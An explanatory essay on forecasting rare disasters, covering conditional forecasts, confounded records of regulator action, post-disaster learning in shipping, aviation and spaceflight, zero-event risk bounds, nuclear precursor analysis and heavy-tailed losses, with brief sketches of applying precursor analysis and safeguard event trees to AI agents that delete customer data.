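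Bussière's last reply is to use a *conditional forecast*, which is a claim about what will happen if people do, or do not, take a stated action. "Without higher reserves, this country will have a crisis" remains a reasonable claim after the country raises its reserves and avoids the crisis. In Bussière's ideal system, governments act as soon as conditions enter a "danger zone", and the model then correctly predicts that there will be no crisis.

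This removes the contradiction, but it makes the forecast harder to check. If the government acts and no crisis follows, the warning may have been right, or the country may never have been in danger. Only cases in which nobody acted can test the claim about inaction, and under Bussière's ideal system there would be no more of them. A government that always acted could keep paying for precautions it didn't need, and its record wouldn't reveal the mistake.

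Whether a forecast stays accurate also depends on what triggers the action. The regulators in the earlier example can cut a 40% risk to 20%. If they announce that they will act whenever debt and asset prices cross fixed thresholds, a forecaster can publish 20% and be right. If they act only when the published risk is at least 30%, they won't act on a forecast of 20%, and the risk stays at 40%. Lucas's advice to announce rules in advance therefore helps as long as the rules depend on economic conditions and not on the forecast.

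### Recovering two rates from one record

Most real records mix cases in which someone acted with cases in which no one did. Suppose that a danger zone carries a 40% risk of crisis without action and 20% with it, and that regulators act in 60% of cases, regardless of how serious each case is. A record of 1,000 cases would look like this:

| | Cases | Crises | Crisis rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators acted | 600 | 120 | 20% |
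| Regulators did not act | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Whole record | 1,000 | 280 | 28% |

Someone who has only the totals will conclude that the danger zone carries a 28% risk. That is 8 points too high if regulators always act and 12 points too low if they never do. It is a good forecast only if regulators keep acting in about 60% of cases. Greenwood and colleagues found a figure of about 40% for danger zones in credit, which is a similar blend because it reflects whatever governments did at the time.

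Knowing that regulators acted 60% of the time does not separate the two rates:

0.6 × (risk with action) + 0.4 × (risk without action) = 28%

The rates of 20% and 40% satisfy this equation, but so do 10% and 55%. So do 28% and 28%, which would mean that action has no effect, and 40% and 10%, which would mean that action causes crises.

To recover the real rates, someone has to record every entry into the danger zone, including those after which nothing happened. For each entry, the record must show whether regulators acted, what they did and when, and whether a crisis followed within a fixed period. It should also include the date and content of any published warning, since investors may respond to a warning even if regulators don't. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the release of a prediction as an intervention in its own right. Cases without a warning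 are needed for comparison. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the original theory of performative prediction does not consider what happens when no model is in use, so it cannot define the effect of introducing one.

Even this record will mislead if regulators act mainly in the worst cases. Suppose that half of the 1,000 cases are severe, with a 60% risk of crisis if nobody acts, and half are mild, with a 20% risk. The average risk without action is still 40%, and action still halves the risk in every case. Regulators now act in 90% of severe cases and 30% of mild ones, which is again 60% overall.

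| | Crises when regulators acted | Crises when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 135 of 450 (30%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Mild cases | 15 of 150 (10%) | 70 of 350 (20%) |
| All cases | 150 of 600 (25%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

The bottom row makes action look useless, although it halved the risk in both severe and mild cases. Most of the cases where regulators acted were severe, and most of the others were mild, so the comparison mixes the effect of acting with the severity of the case. If regulators had acted in every severe case and in 100 mild ones, the crisis rate would have been about 27% with action and 20% without, and action would have looked harmful.

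An analyst who knows how severe each case was can compare cases of the same severity. Action cuts the rate from 60% to 30% in severe cases and from 20% to 10% in mild ones. Because the two groups are equal in size, averaging them gives the original rates of 40% without action and 20% with it. But this method requires a record of how severe each case looked when regulators made their decision, including any private information that influenced them. It also requires some severe cases in which regulators did nothing. In this example, those make up only 5% of the total, which would be about four cases in a record as small as the 75 country-years that Greenwood and colleagues had for the business danger zone. If regulators always act in severe cases, the analyst can't learn from the record what would have happened otherwise and has to rely on a theory of how crises develop.

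A forecast of AI failures should likewise state which safeguards it assumes. For example, a forecast of how often AI agents will delete customers' data could give one rate for agents that need a person's approval before each deletion and another for agents that don't. To estimate both rates, companies would have to record which safeguards were running during each task and how dangerous the task looked beforehand, even for tasks that went well. They will probably put the strictest safeguards on the riskiest work, so a simple comparison could make good safeguards look useless, as in the table above. Lucas's point also applies, because customers who learn that a person checks every deletion may start giving the agents more sensitive work.

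## What do regulators and firms learn after a disaster, and how long does it last?

A forecaster needs to know how a government responded to a disaster, because some responses reduce the risk and others only change who is in charge. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in ten case studies. They ranged from cosmetic changes that hid inaction to tighter standards and the reorganisation of whole agencies. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014), a talk by one of the book's editors, adds replacing officials, raising penalties, funding research and handing part of the regulator's job to insurers.

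The size of a disaster doesn't determine the response to it. The Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska in March 1989 led Congress to rewrite American oil-pollution law. Yet it ranks only 36th by size among tanker spills since 1967, according to *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026), an annual count by ITOPF, a body that works on ship-source pollution. In 1991 the ABT Summer spilled seven times as much oil, but 700 nautical miles off Angola.

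According to Wiener, the response to a disaster depends partly on how near it was, how surprising it was, and whether the public can identify a victim or a villain. Nearness can also be technical, so regulators who think a foreign plant is unlike their own may decide they can learn nothing from its accident. According to Balleisen's *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014), reform tends to go further when officials already have a blocked proposal they want to pass, or when several crises come in a row.

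*Policy Shock* can't show how often disasters lead to reform, because the editors mostly chose cases in which reform followed. In the closing chapter, Balleisen and colleagues suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy produced no significant regulatory change. Balleisen also notes that reform often takes a decade or more, so a forecaster may face a mixture of old and new conditions for years.

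### The Oil Pollution Act of 1990

The law passed after the Exxon Valdez spill made shipowners liable for more of the cost of a spill, with no limit in cases of gross negligence. It also required tankers and oil barges in US waters to have double hulls, in which a second wall separates the cargo from the outer hull. Single-hull ships had to leave service in stages between 1995 and 2015.

Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, used annual figures for 1976–2004 to test whether the Act reduced the number of spills. Both had worked for the US Coast Guard, which wrote the detailed rules. They allowed for the amount of oil shipped, the number and size of tankers, and the price of oil, since owners may take more care of a valuable cargo. Their model for spills of over 10,000 gallons has this form:

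ln(expected spills) = constant + effects of traffic, fleet, ship size and oil price − 0.993 × A − 0.019 × D

A is 1 from 1991 onwards and 0 before. D is the percentage of the world's tankers with double hulls. Because e^−0.993 is about 0.37, the model implies 63% fewer large spills a year under the Act, before counting any effect of double hulls. The same calculation for all spills over 1,000 gallons gives 45%. Homan and Steiner also estimate that without the Act there would have been 26 large spills in 2004, rather than the five that occurred.

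The figure of 26 is uncertain because it comes from extending a model fitted to 15 annual observations by 14 years. The 63% includes the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time as the Act, because it comes from a variable that switches on in 1991 and stays on. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) names several other possible causes of the decline in spills, including stricter checks by ports and better inspections by the companies that hire tankers. Spills were also falling before the Act. ITOPF recorded an average of about 79 spills of at least seven tonnes worldwide each year in the 1970s and 45 in the 1980s.

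Still, the National Research Council counted 18 tanker and barge spills of over a million gallons in American waters between 1973 and 1990, an average of one a year, and none from 1991 to 1995. If such spills had kept occurring at random at the old rate, the chance of a five-year gap would have been under 1%. Higher liability could explain the gap, since owners faced it from the start, but double hulls can't, because the phase-out of single hulls had barely begun. The Act therefore probably prevented many spills, but 63% is better read as the size of the drop around 1991 than as the effect of the law.

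Homan and Steiner counted spills but did not model the amount of oil spilled, which can change at a different rate. In ITOPF's figures, the number of spills worldwide fell by 21% between the 1980s and the 1990s, but the amount of oil lost fell by only 3%. Ten spills accounted for 73% of the oil lost in the 1990s.

### What firms learn, and from whose failures

Firms also change after their own accidents, whether or not the law does. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents at 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They tested whether an airline's accidents and incidents over the previous three years predicted its rate of accidents and incidents, controlling for its size, age and profits and the severity of the earlier events.

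Airlines with more past events did slightly better afterwards. Each additional recent event was associated with about 0.04 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about four. The variety of causes mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes behind an airline's typical event was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about a fifth of the average.

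An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of why an airline might learn more from different kinds of accidents than from similar ones. The executive's airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing, and in the other, mechanics forgot to put covers back on the engines. Because the accidents seemed unrelated, the airline looked for deeper causes and found that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying to get their flights out on time. If both accidents had involved de-icing, the airline might simply have blamed the pilots.

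Making a given type of error did not make an airline less likely to repeat it, except in accidents with a single cause. Some of the general improvement may be luck, since an airline that has just had a few unusually bad years will probably have better ones next, even if it learned nothing.

Madsen and Vinit Desai compared learning from failure with learning from success in space launches in *Failing to Learn?* (2010). Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail later. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that they found little significant learning from success.

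They also estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures and 34% of what they had learned from successes. If the loss continued at the same rate, half of the knowledge from a failure would be gone in about six years. The researchers inferred this knowledge from later launch results and did not measure what engineers remembered.

The evidence on learning from other firms' failures is weaker. Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines with several types of aircraft improved as the industry flew more miles, while airlines with more uniform fleets did not. But technology also improves and regulation gets stricter as total miles increase, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of other airlines' accidents.

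Individual cases show that firms can miss lessons from other organizations. Investigators of the 2000 Air France Concorde crash found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France had not made them. On the third launch of SpaceX's Falcon 1, leftover thrust drove the first stage into the second after they separated. The Space Review reports that a Thor missile had hit its own payload for the same reason about 40 years earlier.

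### How adaptation misleads a forecaster

Sometimes a reform removes the main kind of failure in the record. In 2021 a tug tore a four-foot hole in the outer hull of the tanker Polar Endeavor at Valdez, the Alaskan port from which the Exxon Valdez had sailed. The inner hull held, and no oil spilled, according to Blank Rome's *The Legacy of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*. The National Research Council projected that replacing all single hulls with double hulls would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings. If that is right, a forecaster who applied the single-hull record to a double-hull fleet would predict about five times as many of these spills as would occur.

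Risk can also move to places the rule doesn't cover. By 2002 the Act barred large single-hull tankers aged 23 or over from most US ports, but international rules let many of them trade elsewhere until they were 30. That November the Prestige, a 26-year-old single-hull tanker, broke up off Spain and spilled 63,000 tonnes of oil, well over the Exxon Valdez's 37,000. The Prestige might have been trading in Europe anyway. Any shift of old ships out of American waters also did not cancel the overall gain, since the number of spills worldwide kept falling.

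After the attacks of September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors that pilots could lock against hijackers. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used the lock to keep the captain out and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. A record of past hijackings would have supported requiring these doors, but it would have given little warning that a pilot might use one to lock out a colleague and crash the plane.

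Other improvements weaken as people forget the disaster. In 2002 insulating foam broke off during a launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. The next year foam struck the shuttle Columbia, which was destroyed with its crew of seven, and investigators then recommended 29 changes. Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011) describe the causes as reminiscent of those of the Challenger disaster 17 years earlier. If NASA lost knowledge at the rate Madsen and Desai estimated, it would by then have kept only about a seventh of what it learned from Challenger, although their rate is an average across many organisations.

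Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, found a similar cycle among drug companies. Of 146 firms, 48 had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. Afterwards these firms applied for significantly fewer patents and did more drug testing (University of Texas at Austin, *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*), but the effect weakened with time. These measures show where firms directed their effort but not whether the drugs became safer or more dangerous.

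A forecaster who measures the failure rate soon after a disaster may be observing an unusually careful organisation. How long the improvement lasts depends partly on the kind of reform. A tanker's second hull still helps contain the oil after the crew has forgotten the Exxon Valdez spill, but a promise to investigate every piece of loose foam on the Space Shuttle lasts only if new managers keep it when schedules are tight.

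### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even a good safety record that has lasted may be of little use in judging a new design. The 737 MAX entered service in 2017, a year with no fatal commercial passenger jet crashes worldwide. Regulators had approved it as a variant of an aircraft first certified in the 1960s and flown for decades since.

Boeing had fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, and had added software that pushed it back down. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

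The industry's accident rate was accurate, but it came from aircraft without the MAX's software. The MAX's own record was too short to help. A new aircraft with a true rate of 15 fatal crashes per million flights, which would be terrible for a modern jet, would still have about a 5% chance of making its first 200,000 flights without a fatal crash.

This problem becomes harder to fix as safety improves. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) points out that as aviation gets better at preventing accidents, it has fewer of them to learn from.

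### How much weight to give old data

A common way to account for adaptation is to give old events less weight. Haunschild and Sullivan tried several weighting schemes on their airline data and got the best fit by using only the previous three years, with full weight on the latest year, two-thirds on the second and one-third on the third. A window this short makes sense for frequent incidents, but for rare disasters it can exclude all the available evidence.

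ITOPF's tanker spill figures can be used to test how well someone at the end of 2017 could have forecast spills from 2018 to 2025. The forecaster would predict how many spills would be at least seven tonnes and how many would reach 67,000 tonnes, the size of the twentieth-largest spill on record.

| Data used for the forecast | Spills of 7 tonnes or more | Spills of 67,000 tonnes or more |
|---|---|---|
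| All years, 1970–2017 | 306 | 3.0 |
| Last ten years, 2008–2017 | 56 | 0 |
| Number of spills from the last ten years, share of very large ones from all years | 56 | 0.5 |
| Actual, 2018–2025 | 53 | 1 |

The full record would have predicted nearly six times too many spills. The last ten years predict the number almost exactly but contain no very large spill. In January 2018 the tanker Sanchi collided with another ship off Shanghai and lost 113,000 tonnes of oil, more than twice as much as all the world's tankers had spilled in the previous ten years. (It was a light oil that did less environmental damage than some crude spills.)

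The third forecast combines the two records. About 1% of the spills between 1970 and 2017 were very large, and 1% of 56 is roughly half a spill. One event isn't enough to confirm this estimate, but the estimate is a better basis for planning than zero. The method assumes that a spill today is as likely to become enormous as one in the 1970s. That may be too pessimistic, because the same method would have predicted three or four very large spills between 1997 and 2017, and there were none.

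A forecaster can do better by judging each old disaster on its cause as well as its age. Now that tankers have double hulls, the Exxon Valdez spill deserves less weight than a collision followed by fire, as on the Sanchi, because a second hull would probably have kept much of the Exxon Valdez's oil in. Nuclear accident rates also fell after Chernobyl, so people who study reactors must also decide how much weight to give older accidents. Dropping every event before a certain date is reasonable only if the later record includes severe events, or if someone can show that the old ones could no longer happen. A cutoff at 2000 would remove 19 of the 20 largest spills on ITOPF's list.

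Leaving out some types of event can hide severe cases as effectively as a cut-off date can. ITOPF's figures exclude wells and pipelines, but the largest accidental oil spills have come from well blowouts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* (2017). Old data also deserve more weight when recent improvement depends on people staying careful, because the earlier failure rate could return.

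## How is the chance of a rare disaster estimated from smaller events?

The tanker record contains some enormous spills, but a disaster that has never happened has a count of zero. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication can be fairly confident that its risk is below 1%.

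The rule gives the largest risk at which a clean record is still plausible. If each trial carries a risk p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05.

A clean record proves very little about the risk of a rare catastrophe. According to *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), international guidelines require a yearly risk of core damage of at most 1 in 10,000 at older nuclear plants and 1 in 100,000 at new ones. Operators would need 30,000 reactor-years without core damage to show from a clean record alone that they meet even the older standard. By 2018 the world had about 15,000 reactor-years of experience, including the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents. An AI company that has released 30 models without a catastrophe can rule out only a risk above roughly 10% per release.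 Even that assumes every release was equally risky, which is doubtful if each model can do more than the one before.

People also misuse the upper limit as an estimate. Suppose a company lists 20 kinds of disaster, none of which has happened in 1,000 trials. If it assigns each kind the upper limit of 0.3% per trial, the total comes to 6%. But because no disaster of any kind happened in those trials, the upper limit for the total is also 0.3%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire in later calculations, and recommends using whatever else is known about the risk. For many technologies, that means data on smaller failures.

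### From near miss to probability

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, traces the programme to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear power. That study combined the failure rates of equipment and operators to estimate how often a reactor core would melt. In 1978, reviewers recommended that the NRC apply the same analysis to real incidents.

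The main tool is the *event tree*. It begins with a problem, such as the loss of the main water supply that carries heat away from the reactor, and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. Suppose that after such a loss the core is damaged only if the backup pumps fail (a 1 in 100 chance) and the operators then fail to cool the core some other way (1 in 10). If only the main supply was lost, the probability of core damage is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. If the pumps also failed and only the operators saved the core, the probability is 0.1. The NRC calls this the event's *conditional core damage probability*.

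Analysts can also score a fault that did no harm because the broken equipment was never needed. Suppose inspectors find that a plant's backup pumps had been broken for three months, and the plant loses its main supply once a year on average. The expected number of losses during those months is 0.25. If each loss had a 1 in 10 chance of damaging the core with the pumps broken, the fault scores about 0.025.

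To estimate the disaster rate, analysts add up the scores:

estimated rate = sum of conditional probabilities ÷ reactor-years

Suppose three precursors have scores of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.005, which add up to 0.125. Dividing by 500 reactor-years gives an estimate of 2.5 disasters per 10,000 reactor-years. The 3/n rule, applied to the same 500 reactor-years without a disaster, gives only an upper limit of 60 per 10,000. The extra precision comes entirely from the probabilities in the event tree, so any error in them carries over to the estimate. The first precursor also accounts for 80% of the total score.

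Adding the scores can count the same danger twice. Suppose a disaster happens when a plant loses its main supply while its backup pumps are broken. Each plant loses its main supply once a year, and its pumps are broken 1% of the time, so the true rate is one disaster per 100 reactor-years. Over 100 reactor-years, an analyst will find about 100 losses of supply and score each at 0.01, for a total of 1. The analyst will also find that pumps were broken for a total of one year, expect one loss of supply in that time, and add another 1. The estimate is double the true rate because both calculations count the same coincidence.

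Since 1988 the NRC has generally left out shutdowns in which all the safety equipment worked, which probably removes some of the overlap. Wheatley and colleagues want a stricter definition of a precursor to remove the rest. They also object to giving the Three Mile Island accident a score of 1. The core was damaged, but the same circumstances would not have damaged it every time, because the valve that stuck open might have closed.

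Other errors lower the estimate. Analysts can't score a sequence that nobody has thought of. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC report that says the agency's models missed 30% of the notable precursors at American plants between 2000 and 2010.

### The first American estimate

The programme's first study, Minarick and Kukielka's *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), covered 1969 to 1979. They screened about 19,400 event reports, chose 529 for detailed review and identified 169 precursors, 52 of which they considered significant. They estimated many of the failure probabilities from the same reports by comparing the number of times each system had failed with the estimated number of times it had been called on. They used engineering judgement to estimate how likely operators were to repair a failed system in time.

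*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents: 1969–1979* estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The earlier Reactor Safety Study had put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, so its estimate was 34 to 90 times lower.

This doesn't show that the earlier study was wrong by that much. A core can be severely damaged without melting, so the estimates cover somewhat different accidents. Many of the failure rates that Minarick and Kukielka calculated for individual systems were within a factor of ten of the earlier ones, but such differences multiply along an event tree. If two probabilities are each seven times too low, their product is 49 times too low. William Cottrell, who directed the centre that did the work, wrote in the preface that the new estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times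 too high. That range includes the Reactor Safety Study's figure.

Most of the uncertainty arose because so few events contributed much to the estimate. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of it. The other large contributions came from a 1975 fire among the control cables at Browns Ferry in Alabama and a 1978 loss of instruments at Rancho Seco in California. Cottrell asked whether, under the conditions of early 1979, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected every four years or every hundred, and the record could not settle the question.

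Taylor (1992), in *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, gives the yearly shares. Browns Ferry made up 93% of the total score for 1975, and Rancho Seco 86% of the total for 1978. The total for 1979 was 1.05, and Three Mile Island supplied nearly all of it, although the NRC had identified 34 precursors that year. (A total above 1 is possible because it is an expected number of accidents and not a probability.)

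The next study covered 1980 and 1981 and produced an estimate of 1.6 per 10,000 reactor-years. Sattison gives 23 per 10,000 for the earlier period, so the estimate had fallen 14-fold. But a single accident accounted for about half of the earlier figure, and without it the fall is roughly sevenfold.

Taylor, who was the NRC's executive director, credits much of the improvement to changes that regulators required after Three Mile Island. For example, the backup cooling-water system became 5 to 100 times more reliable. Taylor concedes that the NRC could not prove the connection. Sattison warns against reading any overall trend from the programme's reports, because the NRC kept changing its models and its rules for selecting events. Those changes are a good reason to distrust small movements, but they hardly explain why events as severe as those of the 1970s stopped appearing. A fire like the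 one at Browns Ferry would be reported even under a new rule that left out faulty valves.

A few events still account for most of the recorded risk. In NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019), 19 of the 292 precursors from 1999 to 2018 account for about 62% of the total risk. One of them, a set of faults found at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, accounts for 24% by itself. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years of the programme. Two of the 74 carried about 65% of the risk, so missing one of them would, on average, leave out almost as much risk as missing all of the other 72.

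Faults can also go unnoticed for a long time. Between 2009 and 2018, the NRC identified 90 precursors in which equipment was faulty but no event had yet required it to work. In 23 of them, the fault had existed for at least ten years, and nine of those dated from the plant's construction. When the NRC finds such a fault, it adds the risk to its index for each full year that the fault existed, so the index for a year that seemed safe can rise a decade later.

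The Fukushima disaster of 2011 exposed a more serious weakness, because other precursors in Japan, Korea and India gave little sign that a tsunami could disable several reactors at once. Wheatley and colleagues' precursor estimates outside the United States are rough, because they converted the scores from a seven-level international severity scale. For Japan, Korea and India together, they estimated about 1.4 core damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years without the events of March 2011, close to their estimate of 1.1 for Canada and northern and western Europe. Including those events raises the estimate to 13.5.

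### Fewer accidents, but not smaller ones

Core damage is a yes-or-no outcome, but its cost can vary enormously. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014 that each killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of property damage. It estimates the full cost of each in 2013 dollars, including clean-up, lost output and $6 million for every death. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost.

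The rate of nuclear accidents costing over $20 million fell from the 1970s onwards, with a marked drop after Chernobyl in 1986, and then levelled off at 2 or 3 per 1,000 reactors a year. The median cost of these accidents also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the tail of the cost distribution became heavier, meaning that very large losses made up a bigger share of the later accidents.

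Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. They also suggest that the industry began to report more small accidents, which would lower the median even if nothing else had changed. The claim that the worst accidents did not become milder is therefore safer than the claim that safety measures made them worse. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, by Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, supports the weaker claim. It used an earlier, smaller version of the database and found that incidents became about 70% rarer after Chernobyl, while the distribution of losses did not change significantly.

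A simple model of cascading failures can explain how accidents become rarer as their losses grow. An accident begins with a small loss. At each stage it either stops or breaks through another safety barrier, and each breakthrough can multiply the damage. For example, suppose an accident has a 1 in 5 chance of breaking through each barrier, and every breakthrough makes the damage ten times worse. One accident in 5 will then cause at least 10 times the initial loss, one in 25 at least 100 times, and one in 125 at least 1,000 times.

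If a company prevents half of the initial failures but doesn't strengthen its barriers, it will have half as many accidents of every size, but each accident will be just as likely to become a disaster as before. Regulators who look only at the accident rate could easily believe that the barriers had improved too.

### Extrapolating to disasters nobody has seen

The cascade produces a *power law*, in which each tenfold increase in size makes a loss rarer by the same factor. Researchers often use this form for heavy tails:

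probability that a loss exceeds x = (x ÷ u)^−α

Here u is the threshold, the smallest loss counted, and α is the *tail exponent*. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. The cascade above has an exponent of about 0.7, because 10^−0.7 is about 1 in 5. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimated 0.55 for nuclear accidents since 1980.

The table shows what share of accidents would exceed various multiples of the threshold.

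| Tail exponent | Over 10 times | Over 100 times | Over 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 28% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 4.0% | 0.79% |
| 1.2 | 6.3% | 0.40% | 0.025% |

A loss of over 1,000 times the threshold is about 30 times more likely if the exponent is 0.7 than if it is 1.2. The two cases are much harder to tell apart using the smaller losses, which are the ones with data. With 20 accidents on record, a researcher would expect four to exceed ten times the threshold if the exponent is 0.7, and one or two if it is 1.2. Chance could easily hide that difference. In the cascade, the chance of breaking each barrier is 1 in 5 with the first exponent and 1 in 16 with the second. An error of about a factor of three at each barrier compounds to a factor of 30 over three barriers.

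Researchers who study the same industry disagree by less than this. Estimates of the tail exponent for nuclear accidents have ranged from about 0.55 to 0.8, which still changes the probability of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold nearly sixfold.

An exponent below 1 also makes the average loss infinite unless losses are capped. The estimate therefore depends on the cost of the worst possible accident, which researchers can't determine from the accident record. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette calculate an average loss of about $1.5 billion a year worldwide if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if one can cost ten times as much.

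A power law fitted to smaller events may not apply to the largest. When Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette ranked accidents by the radiation released, the top four (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 Kyshtym explosion in the Soviet Union) formed a cluster well above the line that fitted the others. They call such outliers "dragon-kings" and suggest that, beyond a certain point, failures amplify one another and operators lose control. If that is right, extrapolating from smaller accidents will underestimate the danger. But the evidence is thin, because only 15 accidents were large enough for the test, and a similar test on costs gave a weaker result.

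In 2015, researchers used a statistical model to forecast an even chance of another nuclear accident as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 years, another Chernobyl within 27 and another Fukushima within 50. They described the uncertainty as "tremendous". Such forecasts are very hard to test. This one implied about an 87% chance of a decade without another Fukushima, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence against the forecast.

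A more encouraging estimate came in 2018, when Wheatley and colleagues used precursors to estimate that the rate of core damage at American plants had fallen about a hundredfold since Three Mile Island. They put the current rate below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000. If all of the world's 400 or so reactors were that safe, there would be a core damage accident about every 25 years at the higher rate and every 250 years at the lower one. The higher rate is not far from the 2015 forecast, so the two methods conflict seriously only if the lower rate is correct. The researchers acknowledge that precursors may not fully account for accidents more extreme than a plant was designed to withstand, such as Fukushima.

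### The accident triangle

Many safety managers have relied on a simpler link between small accidents and large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, studied more than 75,000 accident reports and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. He inferred that a company that reduced its minor accidents would also have fewer major ones. In 1966 Frank Bird used 1.7 million reports from almost 300 companies to update the ratio to one serious injury for every 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of damage and 600 near misses. People usually draw these ratios as a triangle with the rare, serious accidents at the top.

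The ratios vary too much between activities to serve as a forecast. A 1991 study of work in confined spaces, such as tanks and tunnels, found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Nobody can check Heinrich's figures because the original files are lost.

The larger problem is that minor and major accidents can have different causes. Imagine an oil company that records 290 falls and 10 gas leaks in a year. Only a leak can lead to an explosion. If the company fits better handrails and prevents nine falls in ten, its accident total drops by 87%, but the risk of an explosion stays the same. That risk could even rise if preventing falls takes inspectors away from the pipes. According to a 2010 study of the oil and gas industry, this kind of attention to minor accidents had kept deaths from declining further over the previous five to eight years, even though minor accidents had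 become much rarer.

The risk of a disaster can also fall while small events remain about as frequent. Taylor found that the most dangerous nuclear precursors largely disappeared in the 1980s, but that those with low scores kept occurring at a fairly steady rate. Anyone who counted precursors without considering their scores would have missed most of the improvement.

Precursor analysis avoids this mistake when its event trees are sound, because it weights each event by how close it came to disaster. In an estimate of explosion risk, a fall would score zero and a large gas leak near a flame might score 0.1. The triangle is still useful for minor and serious accidents that share a cause. If workers keep falling from the same ladder, one of them will probably be badly hurt eventually.

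### What precursor analysis would require for AI

Nuclear analysts agree that the disaster they are trying to predict is core damage, commonly defined as the melting of 1% of the reactor's core. AI has no equivalent agreed disaster. The OECD definition quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property or the environment. These are too different to share one event tree, so analysts would have to choose a particular disaster and build a tree for it.

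In the earlier example of AI agents that delete customers' data, suppose the disaster is the permanent loss of a company's entire customer database. This happens only if an agent issues the wrong command, the permission system lets it through, the person who approves deletions misses it, and the backups fail. If the approver misses 1 such command in 20 and backups fail 1 time in 10, an incident in which the approver stopped the command would score 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. If a company had 20 such incidents in 10 million tasks, the estimated rate would be one disaster per 100 million tasks.

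Those probabilities are hard to find. Nuclear plants test their backup pumps regularly, and AI companies could send the approver harmless test commands to see how many the approver catches. But safeguards may fail together. If a company replaces the human approver with a copy of the AI model that runs the agent, whatever misled the agent may well mislead the approver too. The chance of a miss could then be close to 1, and the incident would score 0.1 instead of 0.005.

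A realistic model would also be far larger than this one. The risk model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland includes over 200 initiating events and 21,730 basic failures and errors, and takes up more than 10,000 pages. Engineers could build it because they know how the plant's parts connect. Nobody can describe the inside of a large AI model in that way, so an event tree for AI would have to treat the model as a single component and concentrate on the safeguards around it. (Scenario models of AI risk could supply some of the branches.)

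Researchers have begun to study the causes of AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration in which Mylius used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports and arranged them in fault trees. These diagrams show which combinations of faults could have produced a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts causes into features of the system, such as how developers trained it, and features of its setting, such as the tools it could use. Both approaches could help an investigator explain an incident, but to score a near miss, the investigator would also need to know how likely each remaining safeguard was to fail.

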